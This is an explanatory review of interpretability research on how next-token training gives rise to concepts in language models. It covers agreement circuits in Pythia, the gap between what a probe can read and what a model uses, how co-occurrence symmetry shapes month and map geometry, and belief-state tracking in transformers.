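# How next-token training produces abstract concepts in language models, and why interpretability has not yet explained it

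## Next-token training, concepts, and what would count as explaining them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust it only to give high probability to the token that actually follows. This is called next-token prediction. Developers don't specify which words are nouns, which sentences are true or where a city lies, yet researchers can often read such properties off the numbers inside a trained model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write that models acquire "a vast array of concepts and abilities from next-token prediction alone".

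Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. They have described in some detail how particular models handle particular concepts, but have worked less on the harder question of why next-token training produces those concepts at all.

### The training objective

At each position in a text the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in large models typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 entries, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). Suppose the text so far is "The key to the cabinet" and the next token in the document is "is". Training scores the model by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token:

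loss = −ln p("is" | "The key to the cabinet")

If the model gave "is" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.99 about 0.01. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If a phrase continues with "is" six times in ten and with "was" the other four, the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and no model given only that phrase can achieve an average loss below about 0.67 nats.

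Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters. The model computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the correct token "is" got 0.25 and "are" got 0.15, the loss falls at a rate of 0.75 per unit as the score of "is" rises, and 0.15 per unit as the score of "are" drops. The training software traces these effects back through the network to compute the gradient, which shows the direction each parameter must move to reduce the loss. Each parameter takes a small step in that direction, and the process repeats with a new batch of text. It repeats 143,000 times for the Pythia models, an open family that researchers use heavily because its developers released saved copies (checkpoints) from throughout training.

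### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting code plus everything the earlier layers have added, which lets researchers ask what a single part contributed. Pythia-1B, with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers at each position.

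Two kinds of component, attention heads and neurons, write to the residual stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At "cabinet", for instance, a head computes a "query" from the stream and compares it with a "key" computed at each position so far. The better the match, the more weight the head gives that position. It then sums another set of numbers, the "values", from all those positions in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet". Only heads move information between positions. Neurons, the hidden units of a layer's feed-forward part, work at one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the result, back to the stream. Pythia-1B has eight heads and 8,192 neurons in each layer.

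After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and closer matches get higher scores. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used these parts to sketch how a model might continue "The man I saw yesterday" with "is". In their sketch, a direction in the stream at "man" marks a singular noun. A head at "yesterday" matches the subject and copies the mark to that position. Later weights turn it into a mark for "singular verb", which the stored vectors of "is", "says" and "does" share, so those words score higher. This is the kind of hypothesis that interpretability tools are meant to test.

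### Concepts, features and the tools for finding them

A concept is a property of the text or the world that many different wordings share. Grammatical number is one example, since "keys", "children" and "the men in the park" are all plural but have little else in common. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a concept need not have a human name, since a network may reuse a unit of information that people have no word for.

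A feature is the internal counterpart, a property that the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a text) encode. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in the residual stream, where moving along the direction means "more plural" and moving back means "less plural". This kind of encoding is called a linear representation. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature affect what the model does. The looser definition, which requires only encoding, has the advantage of separating the claim that a model encodes a property from the claim that the encoding affects what the model does.

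The simplest tool is the probe, a small predictor that is typically a weighted sum of activations. Researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one with the concept, and train the probe to predict the label. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb. They used activations from the last token before the verb, in sentences where one to four nouns of the opposite number separated the subject from the verb.

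An intervention goes further by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentence pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They measured an agreement gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities. In the finished Pythia-1B, the gap averaged +3.48 in favour of the right verb, which makes that verb roughly 32 times as probable as the other. On the partner sentences, where that verb is wrong, the gap averaged −3.48. The team then took a small set of model parts and replaced their activations with averages over many sentences, which removes the information those parts carry about the particular sentence. The gap shrank to +0.76, a loss of 78 per cent, which the team used as a measure of how necessary the parts are. To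 measure sufficiency, they gave the same parts the activations from the partner sentence. The gap moved to −2.29, which is 83 per cent of the way to a full reversal.

Those parts form a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. The circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons, at the subject's position, respond strongly to plural subjects but treat singular subjects much like words that are not nouns. The head carries this signal along a single direction to the last position, where some of the other eight neurons favour the correct verb form and others oppose it. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the circuit kept most of its effect (73 per cent necessary, 82 per cent sufficient). Yao and colleagues point out that it is not the whole mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about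 number, and that they chose and pruned the parts partly by hand.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to name the concept beforehand. It is a second network trained to represent each activation using only a few active features, then reconstruct the activation accurately from them. The features come from a dictionary that has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Part of the motivation is superposition, the still disputed hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A crosscoder is a related network trained on several layers or checkpoints together so that researchers can follow one feature across them.

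Solinsky and Pakhomov trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and found features for "plural noun" and "generate a plural verb". When they removed the plural features from the subject, the model switched to singular verbs. Removing the corresponding singular features had less effect, so the researchers concluded that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, which fits the plural-detecting neurons in the larger model. The autoencoders split grammatical number across several features, including one that responded to plural nouns for people, such as "children", and one that mattered only when other words stood between subject and verb. The choice of unit also affects how big a circuit looks. *RelP* (2025) reports that about 100 sparse features account for most of the agreement behaviour in Pythia-70M, while about 1,500 neurons are needed to account for half.

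### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy measures what an outside predictor can extract, which may not be the concept. In the data of Wang and colleagues, a baseline that looked only at the last word before the verb guessed the verb's number correctly 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for always giving the more common answer. A probe at 80 per cent would therefore have shown very little, but theirs reached 93 per cent. To guard against such shortcuts, researchers also train a probe on a control task, in which each word is given a random label, and subtract its score from the original probe's. The remaining accuracy cannot come from memorising a label for each word.

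Even when a probe reads information cleanly, the model may not use it to produce its output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, but erasing the directions it had found did not reduce the harder models' accuracy. The models instead relied on attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Results were similar in a version with subjects and verbs, where masking the single link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

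Larger models show similar results. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose the wrong one of several candidate answers, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time. In those cases the correct answer was in the activations but did not determine the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyses a true-or-false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. There was only about 12 per cent overlap between the features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high for both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

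Sparse autoencoder features need the same caution, since Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features marking plural nouns than had any effect on the verb.

Models do sometimes use the information that probes find. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, edited a linear encoding of number in BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, and its verbs went from 91 per cent correct to as much as 85 per cent incorrect. Even when erasing a direction has no effect, the model may still use the information, because the erasure only tests whether the direction is used at that place. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may hold a second copy of the information, or reach the same output by another path. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys of the bracket models instead, they found signs that depth and distance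 do help to direct attention.

### Four questions to ask of any explanation

The word "explain" covers several achievements in this literature, and it helps to take them apart.

| Question | What it asks | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Do the activations represent the concept? | A probe that beats suitable controls on new text |
| Use | How does the model compute with it? | Interventions that change outputs in the way a proposed circuit implies |
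| Origin | Why did training produce it? | An account of the data and gradients responsible, tested by changing them |
| Prediction | Could anyone have foretold it? | A forecast, made before looking, of what appears, in what form or when |

Subject-verb agreement shows how much the answers can differ. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues found that a probe's ability to read the verb's number improved fastest at around step 300, while the model's own accuracy on agreement improved fastest at around step 1,400. Some of that gap may arise because the last word hints at the verb's number, and the probe did better than that hint alone only after about 1,000 steps. But Yao and colleagues saw a similar delay in behaviour, with their models preferring singular verbs up to step 512 whatever the subject. A researcher with only the early probe result could have reported that the model represented number,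 but would have been wrong to infer that it could make verbs agree.

The 18-neuron circuit is strong evidence of a mechanism that the finished Pythia-1B uses, but it doesn't show how training produced that mechanism. Yao and colleagues guess that an early circuit forms by chance from features that happen to help, then serves as a scaffold for a leaner one. They leave how and why this happens to future work. Wang and colleagues come closer to the training process by measuring how strongly the loss gradient concentrates on a concept's directions. This measure can show when training acts on those directions, but not why it produced one mechanism rather than another, and Wang and colleagues say it should not be cited as evidence that the model uses them.

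Prediction has a mixed record even in this well-studied case. All ten training runs of Pythia-410M that Yao and colleagues examined had mastered agreement by step 2,000, with a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent, so someone who had watched a few runs could have forecast the timing of the next. But the attention heads responsible differed between runs, and no run had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000. Forecasting from earlier runs is also easier than deriving the result from the training text before the first run.

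### An objective that names no concepts

The training correction after "The key to the cabinet" only adjusts token probabilities, raising that of "is" and lowering those of "are" and every other token. The input doesn't show that "keys" is related to "key" as "men" is to "man" either. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that Pythia's vocabulary does not systematically split off plural endings, so a noun and its plural can be separate entries with unrelated ID numbers. The season, topic or setting of a story is even less visible in the text. Each is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects which words appear. Once a scene is set in a bar, for example, some orders remain more likely than others long after the word "bar" has appeared.

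Next-token training produces concepts partly because they lower the loss. A model that splits its probability evenly between "is" and "are" incurs a loss of 0.69 nats each time one of them comes next, and a model that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural can avoid nearly all of that. But memorising thousands of separate phrases would lower the loss too, and making the verb agree with the nearest noun would work in many sentences. An explanation of how concepts arise therefore also has to show why training arrived at a general property that works for both "keys" and "children".

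Most long contexts in a training set occur exactly once, so the model sees only one correct next token for each. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) points out that, according to neural collapse theory, such training should erase hidden structure and leave representations grouped only by next token. In experiments with three invented languages, models learned the hidden structure early in training, then lost it if they were large enough and trained for long enough. Real language models clearly retain much of this kind of structure, so either their training stops before that point or something in natural text prevents the loss.

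Most interpretability research starts from a finished model and tries to determine what its features do. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, observe that this approach finds circuits but reveals little about the gradient signal that caused them to develop. They study features that are not needed to predict the very next token, so the features' present function cannot fully explain why they developed. Part of their explanation is that the loss on later tokens also shapes what a model computes at the current token.

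What a component does in a finished model may not show how the model first learned the ability, as subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B illustrates. In the finished model, a head in layer 13 carries most of the signal for grammatical number. Yao and colleagues examined earlier checkpoints and found that the model already got 99 per cent of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000, when it relied on two heads in layer 15. The layer 13 head became the most important one only by step 18,000, so explaining its rise would not explain how the model first learned to make verbs agree.

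After pre-training, developers tune models for public use to follow instructions and often train them further by rewarding good answers. A concept found in a deployed model therefore need not come from next-token prediction alone. For example, the true-or-false features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a tuned model, could come from either stage or both. Barez and colleagues describe methods for finding features that tuning has introduced or strengthened, but they also note that a direction that has only rotated during tuning can look like a new feature. Claims about origin are much easier to test on Pythia's checkpoints, which come from pre-training only.

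## How the geometry of months, years and maps follows from word co-occurrence

When a language model processes the names of the twelve months, its activations lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, with December beside January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for months and days of the week in the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Historical years lie along a single curve that bends back and forth through further dimensions. Places form something like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of each name, and it recovered latitude, longitude and dates.

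Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all these shapes to one regularity in ordinary text: how often two months, years or places appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older and much simpler kind of language model, but they also compare the predicted shapes with those in a transformer. The origin of these shapes is explained more completely than that of any other representation in this literature, because anyone with the word counts can calculate them.

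### From word counts to word vectors

A word embedding model gives each word one list of numbers, its vector, which is the same in every sentence. In word2vec (2013), the best-known of these models, training raises the inner product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) when the words appear close together in the text, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. The vectors therefore depend only on how often each word occurs and how often each pair occurs together.

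The statistic that matters compares how often words i and j co-occur, P_ij, with how often they would do so if they were independent, P_i × P_j:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, 1/1.5 (about 0.67) for a pair that co-occurs twice as often, and −2 for a pair that never co-occurs. Unless the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is extreme, M is close to the logarithm of that ratio (ln 2 is 0.69, for example), which is called the pointwise mutual information. Karkada and colleagues computed this table for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

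Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec, given long enough vectors, would make the inner product of each pair of word vectors match the pair's pointwise mutual information. But the vectors usually have a few hundred entries and the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so training has to compress the table of these values. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) worked out the resulting compression in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced the word2vec loss with a polynomial approximation and simplified the weighting of frequent and rare pairs. With those two changes, training minimises the squared difference between M and the table of inner products, and the solution consists of the leading eigenmodes of M.

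An eigenmode is a pattern that assigns a number to every word and that M reproduces up to a constant factor. Applying M to a pattern means replacing each word's number with a sum of all the words' numbers, weighted by the entries in that word's row. The constant is called the eigenvalue, and a large one means that the pattern accounts for much of the table. Vectors with d entries hold the d strongest patterns:

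entry n of word i's vector = (value of pattern n at word i) × √|eigenvalue n|

The model learns the patterns one after another, starting with the strongest. On Wikipedia, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography. With the two simplifications, the model solved 65.1 per cent of a standard set of analogies, slightly below word2vec's 68.0 per cent. Compressing the raw pointwise mutual information in the same way gave vectors that solved only 8.4 per cent, because its values approach minus infinity for word pairs that hardly ever co-occur, and the fit uses its capacity on those pairs.

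### Why distance alone produces waves

January and February co-occur about as often as November and December do. If this holds for all pairs of months separated by the same interval, the month entries of M have translation symmetry, so shifting both months by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged. Real text comes close to this symmetry. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the average value for each interval accounted for 87 per cent of the variation among month pairs in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words.

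The simplest version of the proof assumes vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table, so that the month vectors depend only on the 12 × 12 block of M that holds the months. Number the months m = 0 to 11 and write C(d) for the entry shared by all pairs d months apart. Now give each month the value cos(θm), a wave that completes n cycles in the year, with θ = 2πn/12. Applying M replaces the value at month m with a weighted sum over all the months. The months d places before and after m carry the same weight, and together they contribute

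C(d) × [cos(θ(m + d)) + cos(θ(m − d))] = 2C(d) cos(θd) × cos(θm)

The factor in front of cos(θm) does not depend on m, so summing the contributions from every interval gives the original wave times a constant. The wave is therefore an eigenmode. The sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenmode, with the same eigenvalue. Together, the two waves give each month a pair of coordinates (a cos θm, a sin θm). For n = 1, the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius a.

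Waves with two, three or more cycles a year are eigenmodes too, so the theory also has to show why the circle stands out. Let the year run from −1 to 1, and suppose that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as exp(−distance/s), with the contributions of earlier and later years added in. This curve fits the Wikipedia counts closely, except where a month co-occurs with itself. In the limit of many evenly spaced points around the year, and leaving out a scale factor common to all the waves, the amplitudes are

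a_n = √(2s / (1 + s²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

For s = 1, where the exponential falls to about 37 per cent over six months, a_1 = √(2/10.87), or about 0.43. The next two amplitudes are about 0.22 and 0.15. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the once-yearly wave accounts for nearly four times as much variance as the twice-yearly wave and about eight times as much as the three-cycle wave. A plot of the two leading dimensions therefore shows a circle. Adding a third dimension brings in the twice-yearly wave, which bends the circle into a saddle shape that researchers call a Pringle.

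The circle dominates only when the decay is slow. If s were 0.1, or about 18 days, the first three amplitudes would be 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33, and the ripples would be nearly as large as the circle. Karkada and colleagues also tested the formula on the dates of the year, which are closer to a continuum than the twelve months. They treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the vectors for the 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

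### Years, maps and the success of linear probes

Years do not wrap around, so the argument about shifting both words breaks down at the ends of the range. Karkada and colleagues could still solve the problem exactly for exponential decay. The eigenmodes are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With s = 1, the slowest wave has k of about 2.03 instead of 3.14 and completes about two-thirds of a cycle between the first year and the last, so the curve stays open. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. The prediction assumes that all years co-occur with their neighbours in the same way, but the war years do not because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars.

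The same waves explain why a linear probe can read off a date. The probe computes a weighted sum of these waves, which can approximate a straight line. For evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, a single sine wave with one full cycle accounts for 61 per cent of the line's variance, two sine waves for 76 per cent and three for 83 per cent. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for positions on a map, where r is the number of leading components the probe can use. Their probes, trained on Wikipedia vectors for 1900 to 2020, improved at about the predicted rate. A probe can therefore find latitude or the year even if the model does not hold it as a separate quantity.

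Places are spread unevenly, so no formula gives their eigenmodes. For the 48 contiguous US states, the team instead built a table in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres, and computed its eigenmodes numerically. The strongest eigenmodes varied slowly across the map, as did the strongest patterns in real word vectors.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, replacing Llama's activations with fixed word vectors learned from co-occurrence. These vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent of the variance in year of death, compared with 88 to 91 per cent in the original study. Llama's advantage was mostly in identifying the right country or century. Within a country or century, every kind of vector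 ordered items poorly. Averaged word vectors also cannot distinguish people with the same name. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles avoid this problem, and they matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to recover much of the information the probes found, although equal scores do not show that the transformers obtained it in the same way.

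### The circle without the months' own co-occurrences

The explanation of the circle so far uses only the 144 month-to-month entries in a table of 625 million. Karkada and colleagues set those entries to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 numbers each. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The team left "May" out when choosing the directions to plot, because the word has another meaning.) The inner products between the month vectors even came close to the deleted values.

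Other words make up for the deletion. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" show the reverse. The time of year is a latent variable that affects all of them. In the team's model of this effect, each seasonal word i has a peak time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their peaks. The whole seasonal vocabulary then has translation symmetry, with the months as a small part of it. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deleted block stays at 12 × 12. With enough seasonal words the deletion hardly disturbs the leading waves, and the months'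 links to words like "ski" are enough to put them in their places.

Recovering the circle this way depends on compression. Under the assumptions of the simple proof, full-length vectors would reproduce the zeros and the circle would vanish. Short vectors can't encode every pair separately, so they keep the patterns that many words share. This is one explanation, at least for word embeddings, of why training finds a general property when memorising separate pairs would also lower the loss.

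The team also reduced the table to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month-to-month entries still empty, and recovered the order of the months. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work. Larger sets of seasonal words gave better circles, with an error that fell as one over the square root of the number of words. The team chose the seasonal words by their similarity to the month vectors, so the test shows that such words are sufficient but does not independently identify which words matter in ordinary training.

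The argument extends an earlier one about analogies. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and each attribute multiplies the probability of co-occurrence by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the pointwise mutual information has at most one independent pattern per attribute, plus a constant, and each word's vector is a sum of contributions from its attributes. Subtracting "man" from "king" leaves the contribution of royalty, and adding that to "woman" gives "queen".

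When Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of word pairs that an analogy links, such as "king" with "queen", the accuracy of Wikipedia vectors on analogies also barely fell. In their model, the deletion is small compared with the eigenvalues of the co-occurrence table. Twelve yes-or-no attributes give 4,096 possible words, and the eigenvalues are of that order, while the deletion changes the table by an amount of the order of 64, the square root of 4,096. Karkada and colleagues combined the two models and found that the seasonal waves and the yes-or-no attributes occupy perpendicular directions, so the same vectors can represent both.

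### Comparing the predictions with transformers

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years formed an open, rippled curve, much as predicted. The strongest patterns across US states also resembled the computed ones, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors. For the months and years, the team had estimated the rate of decay from Wikipedia counts, so they did not tune the predicted curves to Gemma's activations.

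The theory matches the shape of the representations better than their size. Even for word vectors, it usually gets the absolute amplitudes wrong, though it seems to get their ratios and the frequencies right. The simple proof assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones. Gemma's activations also contain structure unrelated to time or place. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations. The strongest pattern among the states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the others, and the team left this pattern out of the comparison.

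Some evidence suggests that pair counts matter in transformers too. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learned simple correlations between tokens before complex ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reaches a similar result for a simplified model of next-token training, in which concepts emerge as the principal components of the training statistics. But the deletion experiment only altered a table of counts, and the team did not retrain a transformer on text in which months never appear together. For transformers, the claim that pair counts produce the geometry is therefore still inferred from matching shapes.

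### A circle need not be a dial

The theory gives the positions of the month and weekday vectors, but does not show how a model computes with them. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles these vectors form to add days and months, though later work disputes this for Llama. A point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday might seem to stand for Monday night.

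Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that reading on the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved the activation at a weekday's name around the ring in small, equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect near the output. The effect changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The team also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the hour it predicted. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed that prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction off the ring, which the team had derived from early and late times of day, changed it by one to two hours.

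In this model, the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged on a circle. Some of the jumpiness comes from the output scores of the weekday names themselves, and Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not always mark a natural state. The jumps and the hour results do not contradict the co-occurrence theory, which covers only the positions of the seven words, not the space between them. A continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

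### Chords and stars

In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a line or circle to other kinds of symmetry. They proved that if a group of rearrangements leaves the co-occurrences of a set of words unchanged, that group determines the possible components of the words' vectors, and the text determines only how large each component is. For shifts around a circle, the components are the waves already derived.

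Music is a richer case because a chord sequence can be both moved up or down in pitch and inverted, which exchanges major and minor chords. The team counted co-occurrences among the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. A table exactly unchanged by both operations has only 19 free numbers, but it accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the real table. The theory predicts that such a table produces two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The vectors matched the strongest predicted pair with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, and the chords around the circles followed the circle of fifths from music theory. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, had the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

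Storan and colleagues used stars to test a new prediction of the theory in large language models. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that models asked about closeness in the sky place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and had asked where the sphere came from. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the vectors should consist of spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The harmonics that vary most slowly reproduce the sphere, and the theory implies that faster ones should appear after them. Storan and colleagues looked for the faster ones in the activations released with the earlier study and found them in the expected order in five of seven models, including Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters.

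Text that reflects the sphere was harder to find. In the general Wikipedia sample, co-occurrence had no detectable relation to position in the sky, because most of the names have other, more common meanings. The team screened 24 astronomy books for such a relation and kept four observing guides, totaling 131,000 words. Vectors from the guides matched true positions with an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap. The match is modest evidence because the team chose the books for the relation it wanted to study. Storan and colleagues also stress that many families of words will not have this kind of symmetry.

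### Words with two meanings

The month "May" is a simpler example of the problem with the star names. A word embedding has one vector for "May", which blends the month with the verb and sits off the circle formed by the months. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" was out of place at every layer, but the distortion faded through successive layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

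Karkada and colleagues don't explain that correction or the geometry of hierarchies, such as the relation of "terrier" to "dog" and "animal". Korchinski and colleagues raise the possibility that a better analysis of co-occurrence might explain the hierarchies. The correction of "May" is harder to explain this way, because it depends on the particular words that came before, and a pair count is an average over every context in which the two words appear.

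## Why predicting the next word can require tracking hidden causes

A transformer can infer a hidden cause from the particular words in its context, which a table of pair counts cannot do. If a diary entry opens with snow on the windowsill, a model that infers winter can use that inference to help predict every later token. According to several theories that build on this observation, a good predictor of text has to infer latent variables such as the season. The proofs assume idealised data and, in most cases, perfect predictors, so how far they apply to real language models depends on how closely real text resembles that data and how well the models predict it.

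### Updating a belief in numbers

A simple example is a log that records one word a day, "dry" or "wet". The word depends on an unrecorded weather pattern, which is either settled or unsettled. In a settled spell the word is "dry" 80 per cent of the time, and in an unsettled spell 20 per cent. After each day the pattern has a 10 per cent chance of switching. Statisticians call such a source a hidden Markov model, because the words come from an unobserved state whose next value depends only on its current one.

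The best predictor keeps a belief, which here means the probability that the pattern is settled, given the log so far. Before any words arrive, the belief is 0.5. If the first word is "dry", Bayes' rule raises it, and the chance of a switch lowers it a little:

given "dry": (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

after a possible switch: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second "dry" raises the belief further:

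given the second "dry": (0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.919

after a possible switch: 0.919 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.1 = 0.835

The probability that the third word is "dry" is then 0.835 × 0.8 + 0.165 × 0.2, or about 0.70. If the log had begun "wet, dry", the belief would be 0.567 and the probability 0.54. Both logs end in "dry", so a predictor that uses only the last word must give the same probability for both. The best such probability is 0.644, which gives an average loss 0.013 nats higher than tracking the belief does. Training favours tracking the hidden pattern only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss.

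In this log the belief and the prediction carry the same information, since the probability of "dry" always equals 0.2 + 0.6 × belief. In other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who joins midway and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. A reader who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal probability for the next digit. But if that digit turns out to be 0, the first reader can be certain that another 0 follows, and the second can be certain of a 1. A predictor that discarded the difference between "01" and "10" would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less accurately.

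A recurrent network passes a state of fixed size from token to token. For the network to predict every next token as well as possible, this state must provably hold all the information from the past that bears on the entire future. The proof does not cover transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens instead of carrying the information forward. Shai and colleagues hypothesize that the result also holds for transformers and test this by experiment.

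### Beliefs inside small transformers

In their main experiment, the hidden process had three states and produced three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that different token sequences lead to form a fractal inside it. After training a transformer on the tokens alone, the team fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points formed the same fractal. This structure emerged gradually over training. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the fractal.

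In another process, two random bits precede a third bit that records whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the hidden state of this process, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95), and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). This arrangement appeared only when all the layers were considered together, which is reasonable because the last layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities. Someone had already built a transformer by hand that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the trained transformer's linear encoding must come from training rather than from the task.

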